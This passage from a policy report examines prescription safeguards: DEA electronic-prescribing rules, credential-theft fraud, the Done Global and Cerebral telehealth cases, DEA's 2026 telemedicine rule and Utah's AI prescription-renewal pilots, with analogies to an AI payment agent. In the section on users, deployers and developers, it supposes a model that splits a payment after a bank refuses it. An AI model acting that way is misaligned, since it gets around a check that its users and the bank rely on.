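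The software also has to log who created, changed, signed or deleted each order and check that log daily for signs of interference. The practice must report a security breach to DEA within one business day.

These demanding checks guard against people who have no right to sign, but they do much less to stop misuse by doctors who have it. The DEA acknowledged that proving a doctor's identity wouldn't stop the doctor from writing improper prescriptions or letting staff issue them in the doctor's name. Cynthia Cadet of American Pain, for example, could have put a genuine electronic signature on every one of her oxycodone orders.

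### What a doctor's staff may do

DEA's policy *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (October 2010) allows only the doctor to decide that a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. The doctor must also specify its contents, including the drug, strength, quantity and directions. A nurse or secretary may write these down and prepare the prescription for signature, but may not sign it or make any medical decision.

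How much more the staff may do depends on the drug's schedule and on how the order reaches the pharmacy.

| Type of order | Schedule II, such as oxycodone | Schedules III to V |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | Emergencies only, and the doctor must speak to the pharmacist personally | Staff may phone in the order after the doctor has given them all the required details |
| Faxed | Generally not allowed, but staff may fax a signed order for a hospice patient or a resident of a long-term care facility | Staff may fax an order that the doctor has signed |
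| Electronic | Staff may enter the details, but only the doctor may sign | Staff may enter the details, but only the doctor may sign |

In an emergency, a doctor can order oxycodone by phone without first writing a prescription, but staff can't authorize it in the doctor's place. A pharmacist who doesn't know the doctor must make a reasonable effort to verify the caller, for example by phoning back, and the doctor must send a signed prescription within seven days.

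The weakest point in the scheme is the ordinary phone call for a Schedule III, IV or V drug, because the pharmacist may have only a receptionist's word that a doctor decided to prescribe it. DEA tells pharmacists that they may have a duty to ask questions, depending on the circumstances, which leaves much to the pharmacist's judgment.

Some of the people who pass on these orders, such as nurses in long-term care facilities, don't work for the doctor. DEA recommends, but doesn't require, a written agreement between the doctor and each of these agents. Its sample agreement covers only orders that the doctor has "expressly directed" the agent to handle, and the agent can't hand the work to anyone else. The agreement ends at once if the doctor loses the registration or the agent changes jobs. DEA also suggests giving a copy to pharmacies that regularly hear from the agent and telling them when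 the agreement ends. A pharmacist with a copy knows that the nurse may pass on orders, but not that the doctor approved the particular order being phoned in.

### Stolen credentials

Criminals have got through the electronic checks on a large scale. *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a scheme that ran from September 2020 to May 2023. Its members used stolen personal information to open prescribing accounts in the names of dozens of doctors and sent at least 5,600 fraudulent orders for controlled drugs. The leader pleaded guilty and was sentenced in January 2026 to 65 months in prison.

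Identity checks were supposed to prevent this. The two-person rule presumably didn't help because it depends on there being a real practice, where someone would notice a stranger asking for a doctor's access. The software must also send each doctor a monthly log of the orders issued in their name, but if an impostor opened the account, the log probably goes to the impostor.

U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man Charged with Conspiracy to Distribute Oxycodone* describes another case, in which federal prosecutors allege that a man and his associates took over dozens of practitioners' existing accounts and issued thousands of prescriptions between December 2022 and March 2024. State prosecutors had earlier put the number in the tens of thousands. According to the indictment, automated software could send thousands of orders from a doctor's account within hours, under invented patients' names.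 Signing separately for each patient should have made that very slow. If the allegation is right, either the thieves automated the signing too or the prescribing software didn't require a separate signature for each patient.

Invented patients would also get past a monitoring database, since a search for a person who doesn't exist finds no suspicious history.

DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* (2024) reports that the state investigation began in February 2023, when police on Long Island arrested a man outside a pharmacy who had just picked up two prescriptions that weren't in his name. They eventually traced his contacts to Florida and arrested the alleged leader almost a year later. Prosecutors have not explained publicly how they discovered the Maryland scheme. One case is not much to generalise from, but the state investigation began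 because somebody had to collect the drugs in person and not, as far as the announcement shows, because of an audit log. A fraud that involved only bank transfers would not require anyone to appear in person.

### Whether forgery fell

According to a statement on the New York State Senate website, the state's planned mandate for electronic prescribing would "nearly eliminate" forged, traded and stolen prescriptions. There is little evidence on whether it did. *The Adoption and Increased Use of Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances* (2021) lists less fraud among the benefits of electronic prescribing, but it reviews only seven studies.

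The best national study, *Association of Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances With Opioid Prescribing Rates* (Everson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), compared opioid prescribing in all the states and the District of Columbia from 2010 to 2018. It did not measure forgery. By 2018 doctors were sending 27% of opioid prescriptions electronically, and the share ranged from 9% in Nevada to 85% in New York. After adjusting for other opioid policies and economic conditions, the study found that a 10-percentage-point rise in a state's electronic share was associated with 2 more opioid prescriptions per 100 people.

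Everson and colleagues suggest that electronic ordering may be easier than a separate paper process. That fits the finding from Kentucky that the trouble of searching a database deterred more prescriptions than the information in it. Everson and colleagues also think this kind of fraud was probably a small part of all prescribing. If so, ending it completely would hardly change the totals, so their result isn't evidence that forgery continued.

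*Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, another review, summarises the same study as showing that opioid prescribing fell after electronic prescribing arrived. Prescribing did fall, from 78 to 53 prescriptions per 100 people between 2013 and 2018. But the states that adopted electronic prescribing fastest tended to have smaller falls, so the overall decline is a poor argument for the technology.

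Electronic prescribing very likely reduced the old kinds of forgery, because a patient who never receives a paper prescription can't alter it. The size of the reduction is unknown. The federal rule left paper prescriptions legal, and by February 2020 only 13 states had electronic prescribing mandates in force, so forgers elsewhere could still forge paper prescriptions. Credential theft may also have offset some of the reduction, since someone with a stolen account can issue far more prescriptions than someone with a stolen pad.

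### An agent that prepares the order

None of these rules were written for AI agents, but much of the signing procedure could carry over to the building firm. The agent would fill in the $4,800 payment, as a nurse fills in a prescription, and the owner would sign it. The signing device would have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can operate the owner's computer may also be able to use any password or code stored there. The agent also should not be able to grant signing access to itself or to another agent.

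The DEA's limit on delegation would be harder to copy. A doctor has to tell the nurse which drug and what quantity to put on the prescription, whereas a firm uses a payment agent largely so that nobody has to look up the account number and the amount. If the agent copies the account number from a forged invoice, the owner's signature would still be valid, even though the agent supplied the kind of detail that a doctor has to supply for a prescription.

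Signed payment orders for agents, which use similar cryptography, have the same limit. The bank learns from a valid signature that someone with the owner's credentials approved this amount for this account, and that nobody has changed the order since. Given the Maryland case, the bank should be somewhat cautious even about inferring that this person was the owner. It doesn't learn whether the owner checked the account number against the supplier's old records, or even read the screen, and people often approve things without reading them.

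Prescribing software has to record when a doctor marks each order as ready and when the doctor signs it, so an investigator could spot someone who approves a hundred orders a few seconds apart. A bank could look for the same pattern in an owner's payments, though a long pause wouldn't prove that the owner was thinking about the invoice.

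## Telehealth companies and the 2026 DEA registration rule

The signing rules for electronic prescriptions establish who signed an order, but not whether that person ever examined the patient. Congress had addressed examinations for internet prescriptions separately, in the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008. The Act is named after an 18-year-old who bought Vicodin, a hydrocodone painkiller, from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who had never seen him in person, and died of an overdose. According to DEA's summary, the Act made prescribing a controlled drug over the internet a violation in itself unless the prescriber had evaluated the patient in person at least once.

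The Act made exceptions for seven forms of telemedicine. One covered prescribers with a special registration from DEA, which the agency took eighteen years to create. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, DEA suspended the in-person requirement instead. In 2023 it proposed new rules without a special registration, which, according to the law firm Reed Smith, it had rejected as too burdensome for prescribers and patients. The proposals drew a record 38,000 comments, many objecting to in-person visits, according to MWE's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*. DEA then extended the suspension four times.

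An in-person examination is a weak check on a bad doctor. Cynthia Cadet saw her patients at American Pain in person, and the Act requires only one in-person evaluation. The requirement does make patients travel, but a long drive probably puts off a hesitant patient sooner than a determined buyer. Many of American Pain's customers came from other states. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, Backus (2026) interviewed Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, who said that a patient in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours to see him. Khurana's patients miss in-person appointments twice as often as video ones.

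### Done Global

Done Global was a California company that sold subscriptions for the treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its clinicians saw patients online and could prescribe Adderall, a Schedule II stimulant. The suspension of the Ryan Haight requirement made this business possible.

Done's clinicians signed prescriptions under their own registrations, but the company set the conditions in which they worked. When the Justice Department announced the arrests of Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, in June 2024, prosecutors alleged that the company required first appointments to last less than 30 minutes. They also alleged that it paid clinicians according to how many patients received prescriptions, and paid nothing for later consultations, to discourage follow-up. Subscribers could also turn on an "auto-refill" function, which generated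 a monthly request for more of the drug.

The automatic requests matter because federal law doesn't allow refills of a Schedule II drug. A clinician has to write a new prescription each time, which gives them a chance to reconsider. If the allegations are right, Done's software generated the requests automatically, and clinicians earned nothing for talking to patients before granting them. A registered clinician still signed every order, as the law required, but had little reason to make a fresh decision.

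FindLaw reports that Brody, a doctor, personally wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for tens of thousands of patients, and bragged that he did so without evaluating the patients or reading their records. Even 200,000 prescriptions at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work.

In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted both executives of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, of four counts of distributing them, and of conspiring to commit health care fraud. DEA (2025) called it a $100 million scheme. The health care fraud involved insurers, which often require an explanation before they pay for a drug. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Telehealth ex-CEO sentenced in Adderall fraud case*, prosecutors said that Done sent false requests for this approval to Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers, which lost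 more than $12 million. So Done got past the insurers' check much as American Pain had got past its suppliers' check, by giving false answers.

The jury also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each. The official announcement says she used Done's "technology platform, compensation structure, and clinical protocols" to distribute more than 37 million Adderall pills unlawfully. That is nearly twice the number of oxycodone pills that prosecutors attributed to the George brothers' four Florida clinics, although an Adderall overdose is much less likely to kill than an oxycodone overdose.

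*Ruan* requires proof of knowledge, which may be easier to establish against a company's managers than against a single doctor like Cadet. A company that wants thousands of appointments to go the same way has to tell people how to conduct them, and its instructions and pay rules can become evidence of what its managers intended.

### Cerebral's targets

TechTarget, summarising federal prosecutors, reports that Cerebral, a larger online mental health company, set targets for prescribing. Between May 2021 and May 2022, it tried to raise its "Initial Visit Rx Rate", the share of first visits that ended with a prescription, to 95%. Managers regularly reviewed each clinician's rate, and supervisors could earn bonuses. From about October 2021, Cerebral also had an internal plan to prescribe stimulants to 100% of its ADHD patients. It audited clinicians' ADHD prescriptions and considered disciplining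 some clinicians.

A clinician who met the 95% target could send away at most one new patient in twenty without a prescription. A company can't know that 95% of patients need medicine before anyone has examined them, though the share may be that high because people who sign up for treatment aren't a random sample. A clinician who risks discipline for a low prescribing rate isn't free to find out how many patients need medicine.

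Healthcare Dive reports that Cerebral also had thousands of duplicate patient accounts, and that at least one patient got stimulant prescriptions from several of its clinicians. This amounts to doctor shopping within a single company. The patient may have looked ordinary to each clinician, but Cerebral held all the accounts and could have compared them.

Cerebral began to change its practices in May 2022. It dismissed its chief executive and, some months later, stopped prescribing controlled drugs. In November 2024 it agreed to pay more than $3.6 million, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. In the title of its announcement, *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York blames "business practices" that encouraged unauthorised distribution. Cerebral's reforms probably help explain why it fared so much better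 than Done's executives.

### Two registrations and a further one for each state

On December 2, 2026, DEA published its final rule for prescribers who want to order controlled drugs by telemedicine for patients they have never examined in person. The rule wouldn't apply to the surgeon who prescribed oxycodone after the knee operation, because the surgeon had already seen the patient.

A Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V, which include Xanax and buprenorphine. An Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II, which includes Adderall and oxycodone. Kuntz (2026), in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, lists the seven specialties that qualify for the advanced registration: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants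 qualify if they hold a certificate in the specialty. Otherwise, they need a written agreement with a doctor who has the advanced registration.

Prescribers must already have an ordinary DEA registration. They also need a State Telemedicine Registration from DEA for each state where they treat patients under the new system. DEA (2026) describes this as a credential for states where the prescriber has no ordinary registration. It costs $55 per state every three years. The laws of the prescriber's state and the patient's state still apply, so some nurse practitioners will remain unable to prescribe these drugs even if DEA allows it.

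Before prescribing, the clinician must search the monitoring databases of several states:

- the state where the patient is
- the state where the clinician is
- every state that has an agreement to share data with either of those
- any other state where the clinician has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription, such as one where the patient spends part of the year

This is broader than Kentucky's 2012 mandate and should make it harder for patients to avoid a search by crossing a state line. The last item is vague, though, and a clinician in a hurry can avoid having a reason to believe it applies by not asking where the patient travels.

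The rule will come into force slowly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The rule takes effect, but prescribers can continue under the pandemic exemption |
| About June 15, 2027 | DEA expects to start taking applications |
| August 15, 2027 | The exemption ends, except for prescribers who have applied by then and are waiting for a decision |
| January 1, 2028 | Prescriptions must carry a telemedicine registration number, pharmacies must start reporting these prescriptions, and new record-keeping duties begin |
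| January 1, 2032 | Prescribers must start reporting their own telemedicine prescriptions every year |

Patients keep their care during the change, which is why DEA phased it in. But the pandemic exemption will have lasted more than seven years by the time it ends, and DEA will wait another four years for prescribers' reports. The pharmacies' reports should be more useful because they come sooner and from someone other than the prescriber.

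### What DEA dropped

DEA's January 2025 proposal was much stricter and drew 6,475 comments. DEA says it made its changes in response to commenters' concerns.

The proposed rule would have required prescribers, after three years, to check the databases of all fifty states. Nixon Peabody (2025), a law firm, explains that the delay was meant to give someone time to build a nationwide search system. Until then, prescribers would have checked the databases of the patient's state, their own state, and any states that shared data with those two. DEA dropped the nationwide check as impracticable after reading the comments and reviewing state law. The 2026 rule essentially makes the interim requirement permanent and adds the vague last item.

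Another provision would have required telemedicine to account for less than half of a prescriber's Schedule II prescriptions. A psychiatrist who wrote 100 a month could have issued at most 49 by video. The provision would have ended practices like Done's, but also those of honest psychiatrists who worked only online. Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026) quotes the American Psychiatric Association's warning of "significant disruptions in patient care". The objection seems right. The cap was also weak because it limited the proportion of online prescriptions rather than their number, so a doctor with a large enough in-person practice could have prescribed thousands of times online. Some pharmacies already manage their own share of controlled drugs in a similar way.

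DEA also dropped a requirement that the prescriber be in the same state as the patient when prescribing a Schedule II drug. The requirement would have defeated much of the purpose of telemedicine for people who live far from a specialist, and it probably would have done little about a company like Cerebral, which could have hired clinicians in every state.

The proposed provision that bore most directly on Done and Cerebral would have required the companies themselves to register. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, it would have applied to online platforms that connect patients with prescribers, but not to hospitals, clinics, local in-person practices or insurers. A platform would have had to attest that it obeyed federal and state rules and oversaw its clinicians' prescribing. In the final rule's executive summary, DEA says only that it is not pursuing the idea "at this time" and gives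 no reason.

### Reactions to the rule

Nearly everyone who commented publicly was pleased. Cheri Oz, a DEA assistant administrator, said the rule balanced access to care with preventing diversion. In *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*, the American Medical Association welcomed the end of the cap and the nationwide check, and a change that lets patients use photo ID not issued by a government.

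ATA (2026), the telehealth industry's trade association, counted the removal of platform registration among its "key wins". It also welcomed the lack of a general limit on how many patients a prescriber may see or how many days' supply a prescription may cover. It still objects to the exclusion of primary care doctors from Schedule II prescribing and to the open-ended database check.

ATA also complains that DEA refused to issue guidance for pharmacists on red flags, and it has a good point. Distance from the doctor was one of the main warning signs at the CVS stores in Sanford, but a telemedicine prescriber may be far away for proper reasons. Pharmacists will turn away honest patients if they treat distance as suspicious, but they can't ignore it without losing a once-useful warning sign.

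These organisations' members earn money from prescribing or from connecting patients with prescribers, and the organisations welcomed the rule with fewer limits. They may still be right about patients, whose interests often coincide with theirs. Some commenters on the 2025 proposal, by contrast, worried about overprescribing of stimulants. At a DEA hearing in 2023, Dan Reck, who ran an addiction treatment company called MATClinics, warned that some telemedicine-only providers could become "buprenorphine mills". He wanted regular in-person visits and drug tests, which would also have burdened his online competitors.

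### The signer and the company

The final rule makes individual clinicians responsible for telemedicine prescribing. A good argument for this is that the clinician is the only person who has spoken to the patient and can refuse to prescribe. If a company's registration also covered the prescription, clinicians might come to rely on it, as the pharmacist in Sanford relied on the doctor's registration. Companies can also be hard to define. A telehealth firm could split into a software business and a medical practice, and each could argue that only the other needed to register.

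But an individual clinician can't see or control most of what went wrong at Done and Cerebral. The companies decided how long appointments lasted, what they paid clinicians for and how often to prompt patients to ask for more. A clinician who refused would have lost income, and the company could have found someone more willing, as pain clinics did. Revoking registrations one clinician at a time does little about a company that can replace those clinicians.

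Criminal law did reach the people in charge. Ruthia He received three times Brody's sentence, although Brody was the doctor and signed prescriptions himself. Her sentence also covered obstruction, so the judge's view of their roles may not explain the whole difference. But the sentences came more than six years after DEA suspended the in-person requirement, and by then Done had distributed the 37 million pills. If platforms had been required to register, DEA could have demanded Done's records and, in an emergency, suspended its registration before any trial.

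Some evidence from Florida suggests that this would have helped. The pain-clinic laws that Mizushima and colleagues studied there regulated the business as well as the doctor, and they seem to have reduced deaths. The benefit might be smaller for telehealth, because stimulants are less deadly than opioids and a website is easier to move than a clinic. DEA's reasons for dropping the other three parts of its proposal are fairly convincing, but it appears to have also dropped the part with the best evidence.

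The loss also makes it harder to trace prescriptions to a company. The new prescriptions will carry one telemedicine number, the clinician's, with a suffix for the state, and platforms have no number to print because they have no registration. A pharmacist may recognise a company's name on an order, but DEA will have to work out for itself which clinicians in the pharmacies' reports work for the same firm. If a company sets a 95% target and spreads the prescriptions over a thousand clinicians, each clinician's total may look modest.

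A sensible rule would hold the clinician responsible for each prescription and the company responsible for the pattern across all of them. A clinician who signs without looking would be at fault even under a bad company policy, and the company would be at fault for that policy even if some clinicians resisted it.

### User, deployer and developer

The same division would be useful for AI agents, although none of these sources discusses them. The building firm is the user of its payment agent, the vendor that sells the agent is the deployer, and the AI company that trained the underlying model is the developer. Sometimes one company is both deployer and developer.

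The building firm's owner, when approving the $4,800 payment, is in the clinician's position, and the vendor is in Done's. The vendor decides what the approval screen shows, whether the owner can approve fifty payments with one click, and whether regular payments renew automatically. It may also measure its success by the share of payments that go through without interruption. A vendor that aimed for 95% would have Cerebral's problem, because it would have set a target approval rate before anyone had seen an invoice.

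If one owner in thousands approves a forged invoice, the owner was probably careless, but the vendor's approval screen is the likelier cause if owners at hundreds of unrelated firms do so at a similar rate and customers of other vendors don't. A bank could make that comparison only if each payment record named the vendor as well as the firm, and the new telemedicine prescriptions lack the equivalent of the vendor's name. The comparison would work poorly for a vendor with few customers.

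The developer is less involved in any one payment and may not know that its model is handling invoices. It should be responsible for behaviour that appears in many vendors' products, such as a tendency to split a payment after a bank refuses it. No single user or vendor would be well placed to notice that pattern, and only the developer could retrain the model. Responsibility will be hard to assign, because a model may split payments only under one vendor's instructions, and the vendor and developer will each have a reason to blame the other.

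The user should probably bear less responsibility than a clinician does. The law can hold doctors to a high standard because they have years of training and a licence that depends on their judgement. The owner of a building firm has no comparable training in reviewing an agent's actions. If the vendor advertises its agent as a way to stop worrying about bills, it can't reasonably expect the owner to examine each bill as a doctor should examine a patient.

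## Utah's AI prescription pilots

At Done and Cerebral, a clinician signed every prescription, even if they gave it little thought. Utah has agreed to let software make that decision for some drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a news release of January 6, announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use its AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions. So far, a doctor has had to approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the department overstated the AI's role in calling it the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

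The state did this through a "regulatory sandbox". Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to find out whether the rule should change. The agency that enforces the rule has to agree. In this case that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

### What Doctronic's AI may do

The parties signed the terms in October 2025, and Utah published them as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may renew only drugs on an attached list of about 190, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list contains no controlled substances. A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

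The patient first proves their identity through an outside service, a step meant to stop one person from collecting refills under several accounts. The patient then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks the name, drug and dose. It also searches Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription at a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new health problems, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. The law firm Dinsmore's review of the pilot, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

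The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agreement's permission covers one named company, one described product and one set of tasks. The permission for each act is the renewal itself, which Doctronic's AI is supposed to issue. Its role is therefore different from that of a building firm's payment agent, which would request permits rather than grant them. Utah could not have allowed an AI to issue renewals for oxycodone, because federal law reserves that decision for the practitioner and a state can't waive federal law.

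Like the monitoring databases, Surescripts shows what a patient received but not what has happened since. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a blood test last month showed failing kidneys. The dispensing record would look normal, and the AI would learn of the test only if the patient mentioned it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or see one of its doctors by video. A strict requirement would have shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

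The patient's regular doctor may not find out about a renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber. It sends the data to Surescripts and leaves it to the patient to tell the prescriber.

### From full review to sampling

The AI's freedom is supposed to grow as evidence builds up. Under the original agreement, doctors would review its work in three phases:

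- Phase one: a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- Phase two: for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
- Phase three: doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later made phase one stricter. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 reviewed renewals in that group, and the office must approve the move.

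Accounts of phase two differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in place of a full review, and Dinsmore also says sampling starts right after the first 250 renewals. If they are right, doctors will check about 100 of the next 1,000, and nine out of ten mistakes among them will probably go unseen.

A review of 250 renewals can easily miss rare errors. If the AI wrongly approves a share *p* of renewals, the chance that 250 reviews in a row find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)^250. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 0.012. So 250 reviews without an error would justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 wrong approvals. An error that happens once in every 1,000 renewals would fail to appear in 250 reviews 78% of the time.

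Even the 1.2% holds only if the reviewing doctors notice every error and later renewals are like the ones they reviewed. The second condition is doubtful when a group contains different drugs. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two much stronger blood thinners. If the state uses these classes as its groups, 240 of the 250 reviews could be for aspirin. Even if the other ten reviews found no errors, the error rate for the remaining drugs in the class could be as high as 26%.

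A phased release would have a further problem for payments. After 250 correct payments, a bank would know something about how the agent handles ordinary invoices, but a thief's forged invoice isn't a random sample of those. The thief could also wait until a person no longer checked each payment. Patients can lie to Doctronic's AI too, but few people have much to gain from getting blood pressure tablets by fraud.

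### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. In 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

The 91% is the more informative number because second doctors looked only at renewals that the first had held back, so their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The disagreements weren't necessarily errors, though, since the first doctors had asked for more information and most of the second doctors thought they didn't need it. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

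That is encouraging, but the doctors worked from the information the AI had gathered. In the metformin case, the AI and the doctor might both approve the renewal because neither knew about the kidney test, and this would count as agreement. In a June letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

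The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This may well help patients, but the tuned software would differ slightly from the software the doctors reviewed. The agreement also lists the AI's approval rate as a benchmark but sets no target for it, and Cerebral's 95% target is a good reason not to add one.

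The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reported no serious incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

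Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, and in July it expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The state's FAQ, which is recent enough to cover the acne pilot approved in October, explains how a drug group can leave phase one but doesn't name any that has. The agreement's first year ended in October, and the FAQ describes any extension as a future decision.

### The medical board's objection

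The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on April 20 to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because doses need adjusting and new drugs can interact with old ones, and that without this review a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

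The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

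The reply is convincing about phase one, but the board was largely concerned about what comes after it, and that concern eventually had some effect. The office set up a joint working group with the board and, in its May memorandum, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The FAQ confirms the removal. In the memorandum, the office also called for screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, with current laboratory results on file. Asking for those results is hard to reconcile with the office's claim, in the same document, that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

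The pilot's defenders argue that many real renewals involve no appointment, so critics are wrong to compare it with an ideal doctor's appointment. The office's memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of an uncontrolled drug without reaching the prescriber. The office also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and an AI renewal would remove only some of that difficulty.

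This seems to be the best argument for the pilot. To its credit, the office weakened it slightly by pointing out that a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) ran an opinion piece with a different defence, that very little data exists on how such tools perform in real use and somebody has to collect it. Margaret Busse, who runs the commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the state hoped to learn where AI could be used responsibly in low-risk medicine. Adam Meier, the director for health policy at the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributed the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, as Doctronic does in taking it over, but these interests don't show whether the renewals are safe.

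### Psychiatric renewals and first prescriptions

Utah has since signed similar agreements with other companies. In April, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported on the one with Legion Health. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI may renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics or controlled drugs such as Xanax. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

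In October the state went further and allowed an AI to write initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's AI treats acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults who aren't pregnant and whose acne isn't severe. In the first stage, two doctors must separately approve every prescription.

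| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for mild to moderate acne |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the order | One doctor, for 250 renewals in each drug group | One doctor, for the first 250 requests | Two doctors, for hundreds of cases |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no patient wrongly let past an exclusion |
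| Next stage | Review after the drug is issued | Review of the next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Weekly review after the drug is issued |

Legion's standard is higher than anything Doctronic had achieved by May, but it would let the AI advance with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. Nolla's lower threshold is easier to accept because a poor choice of acne cream seldom does lasting harm.

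In the acne pilot, the company must also report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. This rule suits software much better than DEA's slow process for revoking a doctor's registration would.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment by October 9. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned in June of "scope creep", in which approval for one narrow use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI. Utah's move from renewals to first prescriptions within a year looks like an example, although the state also added more review.

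### State medicine or a federal device

It isn't clear that Utah can authorise these pilots alone. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as the practice of medicine, which would make it a state matter. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that Doctronic's software meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance.

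Bressman also points to a bill, H.R. 238, which would amend the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to let an AI prescribe drugs with a state's approval. It had not left committee by April 2026. Bressman thinks the bill suggests that, until it passes, the law is unsettled at best. The bill is only moderate evidence of this, since members of Congress sometimes propose bills to remove doubt about the law rather than to change it.

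FDA could settle the question but has shown little interest in doing so. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, July). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for FDA's permission. The Utah agreement would not protect them if FDA decided to intervene, because it leaves federal law in force and promises only that the state's licensing division won't act.

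### The doctor named on the order

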